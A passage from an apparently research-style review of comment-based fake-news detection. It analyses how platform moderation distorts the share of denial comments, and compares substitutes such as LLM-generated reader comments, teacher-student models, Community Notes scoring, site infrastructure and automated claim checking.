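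These filters could easily remove the comments that a detector needs. Blocking "fake", "hoax" and "is this true" would stop most informal flags and enquiry posts, and holding comments with links would stop replies that link to a fact-check. Facebook has similar tools. The Victorian Government's *Moderation tools*, a guide for public bodies in Australia, notes that a page can block up to 1,000 words, phrases or emojis and that Facebook also hides variations of them. Meta has tested a tool that automatically hides comments with links. Owners may use these tools against spam and abuse, but a filter that hides all links would hide a link to Snopes as well as a link to a scam.

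Hiding a comment is less conspicuous than deleting it. When the owner of a Facebook page hides a comment, the writer and the writer's friends can still see it, according to Meta's technical documentation page *Comment*, so the writer may never realise that other readers can't. X doesn't notify the writer either, but X's *About replies and mentions* explains that anyone can open the hidden replies through an icon on the original post.

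Authors can automate this. X allows software to hide replies that meet the author's criteria, up to 725 posts per conversation. It also gives developers instructions for sorting replies by topic or with Grok. Substack, a newsletter platform, lets authors write "Reply Rules" for a filter that hides comments automatically. Substack says the filter adapts to what the author hides, restores or deletes, so an author who kept deleting corrections might train the filter to hide future ones.

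On Reddit, volunteer moderators set and enforce each community's rules, according to the company's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*. Someone who posts a false story therefore usually can't delete the replies. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of these moderators, explains that user reports and a rule-based program called AutoModerator send comments to a queue for review. AutoModerator can also filter out a comment before a moderator sees it.

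### Comments that readers have to look for

A ranking algorithm may leave a correction in the thread but put it where few people will scroll. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, updated in April 2026, describes how Facebook orders comments:

1. It checks whether the reader is allowed to see each comment.
2. It puts the comments likely to matter most to the reader first, such as those by friends or by the post's author.
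3. It scores the other comments for relevance, popularity and similar qualities, and sorts them.
4. It filters out comments that may break Facebook's rules.

Several of the signals could work against people who object. The system demotes comments that viewers are likely to hide or report, and followers of a conspiracy page may well report a correction. It also considers whether a comment is "low-effort, repetitive, or off-topic", and a comment that only says "fake news" after many others have said the same fits that description. A detailed correction might do better, since the system also favours relevant and insightful comments.

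X ranks replies higher if they come from paying subscribers or from people the reader follows, and puts "probable spam" behind a button. Because the order depends on the reader, two researchers who each copy the first 20 replies may get different samples. Nan and colleagues cite recommender systems as one reason the mix of available comments is unstable, and warn that patterns a detector has learned may stop working when key comments are missing. On Facebook, researchers can reduce the problem by choosing "All comments", which also shows some comments that the default view filters out.

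### China's rules on comments

In China, the law requires much of this filtering. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, revised its rules on comments in 2022. The rules require sites to verify commenters' identities and review comments on news before publishing them. Sites must also have staff and systems to find and deal with "illegal and harmful" comments.

The rules also require owners of public accounts to check the comments under their posts, and allow them to ask the platform for the power to hide comments, delete them or close the discussion. Owners of public accounts on WeChat, China's main messaging app, traditionally chose which readers' comments would appear under an article, and the rest stayed in a private inbox. The rules forbid deleting or promoting comments to mislead the public, but an outsider who never sees the rejected comments can't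 check whether anyone has done so.

Some of the best results for comment-based detectors come from Weibo collections, which contain only the comments that were still online when researchers gathered them. When the authorities had rejected a rumour, comments that agreed with the authorities may have been more likely to stay online. If so, the collections would make readers look better at spotting false rumours than they were.

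### How deletion changes the share of denials

Suppose that a share p of the comments people submit are denials. A share d of the denials survives moderation, as does a share o of the other comments. The share of denials among the visible comments is then:

visible share = pd / (pd + (1 − p)o)

For example, a page owner posts a false story and receives 100 replies, of which 40 deny it. The owner deletes 36 of the denials and nothing else. So p is 0.4, d is 4 / 40 = 0.1 and o is 1:

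visible share = 0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.64 ≈ 6%

A true story on an unmoderated page might have 12% denials. If moderators have removed enough denials from a false story to bring its share below 12%, a detector that ranks posts by their share of denials would rank the true story as more likely to be false.

Deleting comments also defeats detectors that use the order of replies. In the earlier invented thread, the sequence support, query, deny, deny was about 18 times more probable under the model of false rumours. If the owner deletes the two denials, the remaining sequence is equally probable under both models, and the detector no longer gives a warning. Phrase searches are even easier to defeat. Achimescu and Chachev found only one flag on most flagged Reddit posts, so deleting one comment would usually be enough.

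The formula is easier to interpret when it uses odds instead of shares:

visible odds of a denial = submitted odds × d / o

In the example, the submitted odds are 40 to 60, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 4 to 60. Moderation affects the expected share of denials only through the ratio d / o, so a moderator who removes half of all comments at random doesn't change that share, although the detector has fewer comments to work with.

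### Working backwards from what is left

A detector sees 4 denials among 64 comments and would like to know p. It can't calculate p without d / o, and very different discussions could have left the same 64 comments:

| d / o | What the moderator did | Share of denials submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Removed other comments twice as thoroughly | 3% |
| 1 | Treated both kinds alike | 6% |
| 0.5 | Let denials survive half as often | 12% |
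| 0.1 | Let denials survive a tenth as often | 40% |
| 0.02 | Let denials survive a fiftieth as often | 77% |

Collecting more of the visible comments doesn't help. Even with 4,000 denials among 64,000 comments, each row of the table would fit equally well.

Knowing how many comments the moderator removed narrows the range. Let k be the number of visible denials, n the number of visible comments and r the number removed. If none of the removed comments was a denial, people submitted k denials, and if all of them were, people submitted k + r. Therefore:

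k / (n + r) ≤ p ≤ (k + r) / (n + r)

With k = 4, n = 64 and r = 36, p lies between 4% and 40%. The lower figure would be correct if all 36 comments the owner removed were advertisements. A detector with a threshold of 15% can't classify this post, so the sensible response is to send it to a person or look for other evidence.

The gap between the bounds equals the share of comments removed, here 36 percentage points. Light moderation therefore has little effect on the estimate, whatever the moderator's motives. If a site removes 2% of comments and 15% of the rest are denials, then denials made up between 14.7% and 16.7% of all comments submitted.

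These bounds cover only submitted comments, so they exclude objections from readers whom an author had prevented from replying, or who didn't bother to reply because the owner had deleted their earlier comments.

### Removing insults is not the same as removing corrections

Unlike the owner in the example, many moderators have no stake in the story, and they remove comments for being abusive, irrelevant or fraudulent. This can make the remaining comments a better guide to whether a story is false.

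Fortune (2023) reported that X would let authors limit replies to verified users. It linked the change to Elon Musk's wish to reduce bots and noted that it could also help against harassment. Achimescu and Chachev also see a need for some filtering. They warn that people who want to defeat a detector could flood a discussion with false flags, and they suggest taking users' reputations into account.

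Two more invented threads, each with 100 comments, show when moderation helps. Under a false post, 24 people deny the claim politely, 16 deny it with insults and 30 write something else. The owner of the post plants 30 comments that praise it. Under a true post, three people deny the claim politely, nine insult the author and 88 write something else.

| Moderation | Denials visible under the false post | Denials visible under the true post |
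|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 (40%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Removes insults | 24 of 84 (29%) | 3 of 91 (3%) |
| Removes insults and planted praise | 24 of 54 (44%) | 3 of 91 (3%) |
| Removes nearly all denials | 4 of 64 (6%) | 1 of 89 (1%) |

Without moderation, the odds that a comment is a denial are about 5 times as high under the false post as under the true one. This ratio rises to about 12 after a moderator removes the insults, and to 23 once the planted praise is gone too. In general, moderation widens the difference if d / o is higher under false posts than under true ones. This is likely when most insults come from political opponents who would attack the author whatever the post said, and when the planted comments support false stories.

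Moderation could also make disinformation harder to detect. If readers who recognise a lie mostly reply "you're a liar", a rule against insults removes the best evidence against the post.

If the same strict moderator handles both posts in the last row, the false one still has more denials, and a detector could still find it by using a lower threshold. The serious mistake is to compare the 6% in that row with the 12% in the first. Comparing a post with earlier ones from the same page avoids this, unless the owner deletes denials only under the false posts.

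### What moderators have removed

Researchers have rarely been able to study deleted comments, because most of them are gone, but news sites own the records. In 2016 the Guardian analysed the 70 million comments that readers had left on its site since 2006. Its moderators had blocked about 1.4 million of them, or 2%, mostly for abuse or for disrupting the conversation, such as by going off topic. Articles by women attracted more blocked comments than articles by men, so the removals were not spread evenly. If they had been, moderation could have moved the share of denials by no more than two percentage points, but a few heavily moderated threads could have changed much more.

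For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) collected Reddit comments as people posted them and checked later which ones had disappeared. Over ten months they found 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large communities. They trained a classifier on each community's removals and used it to predict which comments from the other communities it would have removed. Moderators nearly everywhere removed racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks, and losing those comments would do little harm to a detector. But they also tended to remove criticism of moderators, and in many communities they removed opposing views about Donald Trump.

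*Politically Biased Moderation Drives Echo Chamber Formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) found a similar bias on Reddit, where moderators were more likely to remove comments from people whose politics differed from their own. Such moderators gain nothing from a particular false story, but d / o may still be below 1 in their communities whenever most of the people who doubt a claim have different politics from the moderators.

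Politicians and officials have a more direct interest in the replies to their posts. In 2017 ProPublica asked all 50 American governors and 22 federal agencies which accounts they had blocked on Facebook and Twitter, and the answers listed nearly 1,300. Some of those people may have been abusive, and the lists don't show what they would have written. Blocking also stops comments from being posted, so there are no deletions to count and the bounds above can't account for it.

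The speed of removal matters as much as the number of removals. *The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps et al., 2013) analysed 2.38 million Weibo posts over two months, repeatedly checking the pages of users whom the censors often targeted. Among original posts that Weibo deleted, nearly 30% disappeared between 5 and 30 minutes after publication, and nearly 90% within a day. The study measured the removal of posts rather than comments, and its users were not typical. The figures are also from 2012, and automatic filters have probably become faster since.

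None of these studies sorted the deleted material by whether it denied a false claim, so although they can show that removals are sometimes one-sided, they don't provide the values of d and o that a detector would need.

### Capturing comments before they disappear

The most direct remedy is to copy comments soon after people post them and check later which ones are missing, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues did. The collector then has the deleted text and can calculate d and o instead of guessing. Suppose the first copy contains 50 denials and 200 other comments, and a day later 10 denials and 190 others remain. Then d is 0.2, o is 0.95 and d / o is about 0.21. This is strong evidence that someone is removing denials selectively, which is itself a reason to look at the post.

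Detecting deletions requires both an early copy of a discussion and a late one. Achimescu and Chachev collected posts three days after they were posted, because the number of comments and a post's removal status can change in the first few days. This delay suits recording what moderators eventually did to a post, but Weibo deleted material so quickly in 2012 that a three-day delay would have missed nearly all of it. Neither copy can include comments that a filter stopped before publication, so comparing the copies works for deletion on Facebook but not for "Hold all" on YouTube.

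Platforms can make copying harder. Since September 2021, Meta has withheld each comment's ID number from outside apps that read public pages, and only people who can moderate a page can get the numbers (*Page Post Comments*). A researcher can still try to match two copies by text and time, but many comments consist of the same two or three words.

Keeping deleted comments also raises a problem of consent, because some people delete comments that they regret or that revealed something private. Reddit labels comments removed by moderators differently from those deleted by their authors, so a collector can keep the first kind and discard the second. Removed material sometimes stays visible even if no collector saved it. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) describes a volunteer moderator who found that posts he had tried to remove were still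 visible through his own comment history.

X provides something close to a public removal log, because the replies that an author hides remain available behind the icon. A detector could compare them with the visible replies. If an author has hidden 18 of the 20 replies that deny a claim and 2 of the 80 others, a checker can see which objections the author least wanted people to read. Those objections may still be wrong or abusive. An author could also avoid leaving this evidence by limiting replies from the start.

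Official transparency reports are much less useful for this purpose. Discourse (2026), a company that makes forum software, reported that it had deleted 1,507 posts and hidden 1,289 on its own support forum in 2025. The report doesn't break these numbers down by thread or describe what the posts said. Even a count of the comments removed from each thread would let a detector calculate the bounds, and a reason for each removal would narrow them further. Reports by large platforms have another gap, since they mainly cover the platform's own decisions and not the comments that page owners remove.

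Where no log exists, researchers can write test comments and see which ones survive. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites, submitted test posts, and recorded which ones appeared. Censors were much more likely to remove posts about protests and other collective action, whether the posts supported the government or criticised it. Unlike copying published comments, this method can measure filtering before publication. To test the moderation of false stories, however, researchers would have to post denials and supportive comments under real people's posts. The supportive comments would help to spread the story, and both kinds would distort the discussion that other detectors analyse.

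### The same story in two places

A collector can also compare reactions to the same story on a curated page and in an open forum. If 6% of the comments on the page deny the story and 40% of those in the forum do, the page's owner may have deleted denials, or the page may have friendlier readers, as with the two Weibo users who posted the same rumour and received opposite replies.

Earlier stories can help separate the two explanations. If denials usually make up 6% of comments on the page and 12% in the forum, the odds of a denial on the page are normally about 0.47 times those in the forum. Applying that factor to the new story gives an expected share of about 24% on the page. The actual share is only 6%, so the owner may have deleted more comments than usual, or the forum may have attracted an unusual number of sceptics.

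The comparison is weaker if the owner has always deleted denials, because the usual factor of 0.47 then already reflects some deletion. But a checker who wants to know whether the story is false doesn't have to explain the difference. The 40% in the forum is enough to justify a check, provided the forum's moderators haven't removed the people who defended the story.

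## What can stand in for missing comments

When an article has no usable comments, a detector can imitate them, learn from old ones, look for discussion elsewhere or do without ordinary readers' reactions. Each substitute avoids some of the comment method's requirements but adds others.

| Substitute | What it drops | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Generated comments | Real readers | A language model that already knows something relevant |
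| Learning from past comments | Comments on the new article | Older articles with comments and reliable verdicts |
| Off-site discussion | Comments on the publisher's own site | Somebody who shares the article where others can reply in public |
| Community Notes | Ordinary replies as the signal | Volunteers with different views who agree on a correction |
| Website infrastructure | Readers of any kind | Known disinformation sites with a similar technical set-up |
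| Automated claim checking | Readers of any kind | Reliable evidence that software can find |

### Thirty imaginary readers

Researchers were generating readers' responses before chatbots became common. *Neural User Response Generator* produced them from an article's text so that a detector could work before anyone had replied. Newer language models can also write as a particular kind of person, and Nan and colleagues built a system called GenFEND around this ability:

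1. The software describes 30 readers by combining two genders, five age bands and three levels of education.
2. A language model reads the article and writes one short comment as each of these readers.
3. An encoder turns each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. The software groups the comments by gender, then by age, then by education, and averages each group. Every comment therefore counts in three groups.
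5. It measures how much the groups disagree.
6. It gives more weight to groups whose average is closer to the article. It then weights gender, age and education according to the article and the disagreement between groups.
7. A classifier combines the result with the article and predicts whether the article is fake.

To measure disagreement, GenFEND rescales the numbers for each comment so that they add up to 1, and then calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between comments from different groups:

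divergence = sum of p × ln(p / q)

Here p and q are matching numbers from the two comments. Real comments have at least 768 numbers each, but suppose they had only two. Comments with the values (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) have a divergence of 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Identical comments have a divergence of 0. The method assumes each number stands for a viewpoint, which is crude because an encoder's numbers have no such fixed meaning.

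One fake story in the test data described a man who fainted and later died after learning that his wife had spent about 230,000 yuan online. GenFEND correctly classified the story as fake, giving gender 54% of the weight, education 31% and age 15%.

### Results with and without real comments

Nan and colleagues added GenFEND to several existing detectors. The table shows macro-F1 with and without GenFEND on Weibo21 and GossipCop, the two collections with real comments.

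| Detector | Already used real comments? | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 0.763 → 0.793 | 0.807 → 0.846 |
| dEFEND | Yes | 0.800 → 0.810 | 0.867 → 0.890 |
| CAS-FEND teacher | Yes | 0.818 → 0.822 | 0.919 → 0.925 |

On Weibo21, generated comments helped BERT classify about 38 more of the 1,263 test articles correctly. Adding generated comments to the best detector that used real ones gained only about two more, so they are most useful where there are no real comments.

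Nan and colleagues also replaced the generated comments with real ones inside GenFEND. With BERT, the real comments gave lower scores, 0.781 on Weibo21 and 0.839 on GossipCop. But this comparison favours the generated comments. GenFEND requires each commenter's gender, age and education, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 guess them. The real commenters covered on average only seven of the 30 profiles on Weibo21 and three on GossipCop, and the researchers filled the empty profiles with blank text. A method designed for real comments, such as the CAS-FEND teacher, gained much more from them.

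The variety of profiles seems to matter, because BERT's score fell when the researchers kept the number of comments at 30 but reduced the profiles to 15 and then 10. It is less clear whether the profiles work because they resemble real groups of readers or because different instructions produce more varied text.

### Simulated threads

*DELL* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) simulates whole discussions. Its imaginary users also have an ethnicity, an income, a political leaning and a voter registration status. A language model writes comments on the article, chooses which thread a user would join and writes replies. It then analyses the article's emotions, framing and propaganda techniques, checks Wikipedia for the people and places the article mentions, and assesses how the comments relate to each other. Several classifiers use these analyses, and another language model combines their predictions.

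DELL reached a macro-F1 of 0.820 on PHEME, compared with 0.799 for the best competing system. On LLM-mis, a collection that includes misinformation written by language models, it reached 0.928, compared with 0.888. (The paper's headline improvement of 16.8% comes from a different task, recognising propaganda techniques.)

These gains can't be credited to the simulated readers alone, because DELL also adds the Wikipedia passages and the analyses of the article. On PHEME, one version scored 0.820 both with and without the analyses of the comments, but only 0.769 without the analyses of the article. On LLM-mis, the score hardly changed as the researchers removed generated comments from the test articles. Wan and colleagues take this to mean that DELL needs very few comments, but it may also mean that the comments contributed little.

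Ordinary chatbots don't write much like social media users, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts*, trained a generator called CAMERED on real comments. CAMERED adds comments to short threads. When each test post had only two real comments, adding 14 generated ones raised the macro-F1 of the researchers' own detector from 0.762 to 0.801 on Twitter15 and from 0.866 to 0.886 on Weibo 20. That is about five or six more correct verdicts among 140 Twitter posts, and about 26 more among 1,274 Weibo posts.

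Part of that gain may come from the number of comments rather than what they say. On both Twitter collections, a simple detector trained on 16 comments per post did slightly worse than one trained on two when tested on posts with two comments. A detector evidently works better when posts have the same number of comments in training and testing, and generated comments bring posts with too few up to that number.

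Generating a discussion also takes a lot of computation, so *Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates one only when a lightweight classifier has low confidence in its verdict on an article. The classifier estimates the probability p that the article is fake, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. An article with a p of 0.97 skips the simulation, but one with a p of 0.55 may need it.

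Most of the simulated users in this system only react to the article or forward it. A small group of "verifiers" can also look up outside sources and post warnings. The verifiers could bring in real evidence about the event, but then the method is partly automated fact-checking. A fair test of the simulated crowd would compare this system with a detector that has the same evidence but no crowd.

### Learning from old comments

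A detector can also learn from real comments during training and then work without them. *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision for Early Detection of Fake News* (2020) used several kinds of user reaction as imperfect training labels, so its model needed only the article to make a prediction.

*Exploiting user comments for early detection of fake news* (Nan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CAS-FEND. The researchers first train a teacher model on older articles and their comments, then train a student model on the articles alone. The student has to predict the correct verdicts and produce internal representations similar to the teacher's. In this way it learns which kinds of article tended to provoke doubt or anger.

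CAS-FEND and GenFEND used the same two collections and the same BERT baseline, so their macro-F1 scores are easy to compare:

| Method | What it reads in the test | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Article | 0.763 | 0.807 |
| BERT with GenFEND | Article and 30 generated comments | 0.793 | 0.846 |
| CAS-FEND student | Article | 0.795 | 0.843 |
| CAS-FEND teacher | Article and the earliest quarter of its comments | 0.794 | 0.842 |
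| CAS-FEND teacher | Article and all its comments | 0.818 | 0.919 |

The student model does as well as GenFEND without reading any comments, so it avoids the need to generate 30 per article. Both methods recover more than half of the teacher's advantage over BERT on Weibo21, but only about a third on GossipCop. Some of that advantage may come from late comments that repeat a fact-checker's verdict, which no early-detection method could use.

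The student model also scored 0.039 higher than BERT in macro-F1 on a live Chinese fact-checking system, where real items outnumbered fake ones by about 12 to 1. The company allowed the researchers to publish only the differences in scores, so we don't know how many of the model's warnings were correct.

Old comments are less useful when the subject changes. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds profiles from the histories of real users. A language model predicts whether a user would repost a story, revises the profile when the prediction is wrong, and then writes comments in that user's style. The table shows the system's F1 scores with and without training articles on the subject being tested.

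| Subject | Included in training | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Entertainment | 89.1% | 73.3% |
| Covid-19 | 92.3% | 73.0% |

The method still scored better on new subjects than the competing systems did. But it needs to know which users engaged with the new article, so it can't help with a site that has no record of how its readers engage.

### What a generated comment can contain

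A real comment can contain information from outside the article. In the invented story about the tap water, a reader replied that the water company had promised normal supplies. A language model posing as a neighbour could write the same sentence, but it would be guessing, because it hasn't seen the company's notice and can't check whether the water is running.

The argument can be put more exactly. Let V be whether the article is true, A its text, K everything stored in the language model and G the generated comments. If the model has no access to outside sources, it produces G from A and K, plus some randomness that has nothing to do with the event. Therefore:

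P(V | A, K, G) = P(V | A, K)

Anyone who could already make full use of the article and the model's knowledge would learn nothing from the generated comments, so the comments' likelihood ratio would be 1. Real comments could still tell that reader something new, because they can also depend on what happened and who saw it.

Generated comments can still help a detector that doesn't make full use of A and K. BERT contains far less knowledge than a large language model, and comments can pass some of that knowledge on. Even the large model may not use all its knowledge when asked only for a verdict. Nan and colleagues tested this by having the same language model write the comments and classify the articles. On Weibo21, the model's macro-F1 was 0.680 with the article alone and 0.740 with its own comments added. On GossipCop, where they used a different model, the score rose from 0.603 to 0.657.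 The comments added no new evidence, so the improvement must have come from how the model processed what it already had.

Such gains could come from at least three sources: a better reading of the text, facts stored in the model, or a fuller input for a detector built to use comments. The following experiments could tell them apart.

| Experiment | If the gain comes from better reading | If it comes from stored facts | If it comes from a fuller input |
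|---|---|---|---|
| Use only events that happened after the model's training | It remains | It disappears | It remains |
| Change one fact in true articles to make false copies, and test on both versions | It disappears | It remains | It disappears |
| Give each article the comments generated for a different one | It disappears | It disappears | It remains |

The results so far can't rule out that the models relied on facts memorized in training. The newest articles in Weibo21 date from March 2021 and those in GossipCop from December 2018, but the models that commented on them came out years later, so their training data may have included the fact-checks.

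Another useful test would be to replace the 30 comments with 30 plain notes that the same model writes about the article. If the notes worked just as well, the imaginary readers would be unnecessary.

In one of GenFEND's failures, the generated comments added nothing useful. A fake story from Guangzhou accused a foreign teacher of having sex with students as a reward for good English scores. The generated readers were shocked and demanded punishment, but none of the comments Nan and colleagues quote questioned whether the story was true. The real commenters they quote joked about the story and didn't question it either.

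### Do the imaginary readers resemble real ones?

*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) compared generated comments with 9,947 real ones from 207 Reddit communities, written in response to 2,166 news articles about Covid-19. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one comment per post, either with or without being given the community's name. The name helped it match a community's average attitude considerably, but helped much less in matching the community's reaction to a particular article.

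The attitude of the generated comment matched that of the community 59% of the time without the name and 63% with it. Choosing an attitude at random would have matched 40% of the time, and copying that of the most popular real comment would have matched 68%. So the model does capture something about readers, but detection depends on identifying whether a particular article drew an unusual reaction, and the model is worst at that.

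Generated comments can be sarcastic as often as real ones without matching their tone on individual posts. Without a description of the community, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was sarcastic in 37% of its comments, compared with 22% of the real comments. Adding a description and instructions to reason step by step lowered its share to 22%, but its tone then matched the real comments on the same post 31% of the time, down from 36%.

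Both models also wrote overly negative comments on articles that the real communities had not received negatively. A detector that treats negative comments as a warning would raise false alarms on such articles. The task was probably easier than commenting on fresh news, because the articles and discussions dated from 2020 and could have been in the models' training data.

Demographic profiles may not make the imitation more accurate either. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) used language models to rate how likely readers were to click on competing headlines from the website Upworthy. A panel of ten demographic personas picked the most-clicked headline 39% of the time with one model and 42% with another. A generic reader did so 55% and 62% of the time, from the same number of ratings. A less controlled comparison on Reddit posts favoured the personas,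 and clicks are a different reaction from comments. Still, it would be worth testing GenFEND against 30 comments from a generic reader.

### Discussion on other sites

If a publisher has no comment section, its readers may still discuss the article on Reddit or X. These are real comments and can contain new facts, so they offer most of the benefits of on-site comments. However, someone has to share the article where others can see it and reply.

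The software first has to find the discussion. It can search for the article's address, after removing tracking codes and expanding shortened links. It can then search for the headline, since some people post a screenshot instead of a link. When a network such as Pravda publishes the same story on many sites, the software should also combine the discussions of all the copies, because a doubt about the Slovenian version is just as relevant to the German one.

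Reddit data that Achimescu and Chachev collected in the first half of 2020 gives an idea of how many unreliable sites readers discuss. Users in the communities studied shared articles from 153 of the 369 domains that NewsGuard listed as unreliable. The other 216, or 59%, had no discussion there. At most 41% were discussed, because a shared link may attract no comments. Readers had flagged just over half of the 153 sites, so roughly a fifth of all the listed sites received at least one recognisable flag in six months.

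Coverage of individual articles was much worse. The software found flags on fewer than 4% of the articles that users shared from these sites, and the sites presumably published many more that nobody shared. Some of the missing discussions might have been on X or in other Reddit communities. But NewsGuard had already found and rated these sites, and a new site would probably be less well known.

Where a discussion exists, it may contain a useful signal, such as the more negative tone Zhu and colleagues found under fake news on Reddit. But the people in an off-site discussion are not a representative sample of the article's readers. Someone may have posted the link in a group that trusts the source, or posted it to mock the article, in which case nearly every reply will be hostile. A detector should compare an article with others shared in the same community and record an article that nobody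 shared as missing data.

### Corrections by volunteers

Community Notes also needs real people, but they have to sign up, and volunteers with different views have to agree on a correction.

X has published its scoring method. The core of the model predicts how a volunteer will rate a note:

predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

Here μ is the average rating and i(user) is how generously the volunteer usually rates. The two f values represent the viewpoints of the volunteer and the note, which the software learns from past ratings. The last term accounts for people who like a note because it suits their side. The remaining term, i(note), is the note's general helpfulness, and the note appears publicly if this is high enough.

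Suppose 90 volunteers from one side and 10 from the other rate two notes, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. To keep the arithmetic simple, let f(user) be +1 for the larger side and −1 for the smaller, and let μ and i(user) be zero. All 90 rate the first note helpful and all 10 rate it unhelpful, so its average is 0.9. But the model fits these ratings with an f(note) of 0.5 and an i(note) of 0.5. The second note is rated helpful by 80% of each side, so its average and its i(note) are both 0.8, and it ranks higher.

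This rule makes it harder to use notes for political attacks, because a note that pleases only one party stays hidden. The rule can also hide an accurate note if the two parties disagree about the facts. Volunteers choose which posts to correct, so they may still prefer to write about opponents. They may also overlook a plausible falsehood, because people only correct posts they suspect. For the same reason, they could miss the calm medical claims that attracted few critical replies on Twitter.

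Agreement also takes time, so most replies to a post come before its note. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) analysed more than 2.2 million comments and found that users were trying to fact-check posts before the notes appeared. Where comments are open, volunteers could therefore use them to decide which posts to look at first.

Community Notes has the same weakness as other off-site discussion when an article is on a closed site. A note is attached to a post, so somebody has to share the article on a platform that has notes before it can get one. The correction doesn't automatically appear on the article's own site or in a private chat where the article is shared.

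### Clues in a website's set-up

A website's infrastructure provides evidence even when the site has no readers. The 2020 detector by Hounsel and colleagues used a site's registration, security certificate and hosting, all of which can exist before the site publishes its first story. Even the owner of a perfect-looking clone of a newspaper's site has to register a different address and find a company to host it.

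Instead of comments, the method needs examples of earlier disinformation sites whose owners made similar technical choices. Owners can change those choices more easily than they can change readers' opinions. They can buy an old domain or use the same hosting company as thousands of respectable small businesses, so a detector trained on sites from 2020 would need regular updating.

False alarms are a serious problem at the scale of that test, 1.3 million websites in five days. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of that many legitimate sites, checkers would have to clear about 2,600 sites a day. Restricting the search to sites that look like news would reduce the number considerably.

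A site's set-up also can't show which of its articles are false. The method works well for finding cloned newspapers and networks of related sites, where the publisher is the main problem. It helps little with a false story in a normally reliable newspaper, or with a post on Facebook or Telegram, where every author uses the platform's infrastructure.

### Checking the claim directly

A language model with a search tool can look for evidence about the claim without using readers' reactions. In the water example, it would identify the checkable statement, search for announcements by the city and the water company, and compare them with the post. Unlike generated comments, the search results can contain information about the event that was in neither the article nor the model. A human checker can also verify them.

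Early results were poor. In the DELL experiments, giving a language model retrieved text raised its macro-F1 only from 0.459 to 0.464 on PHEME and from 0.597 to 0.624 on LLM-mis. The models tested were far weaker than newer ones such as Grok. In the 2026 comparison by Renault and colleagues, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

Better models will still need evidence. When a hoax is an hour old, there may be no official statement, and a search may return only copies of the hoax. Software that counted every copy of the story about Zelenskyy's call with Belgium's prime minister as a separate confirmation would report that the call had happened. It should trace the copies back to their single source and look for an independent report. If it finds none, it should report that there isn't enough evidence, and someone will still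 have to phone the prime minister's office.
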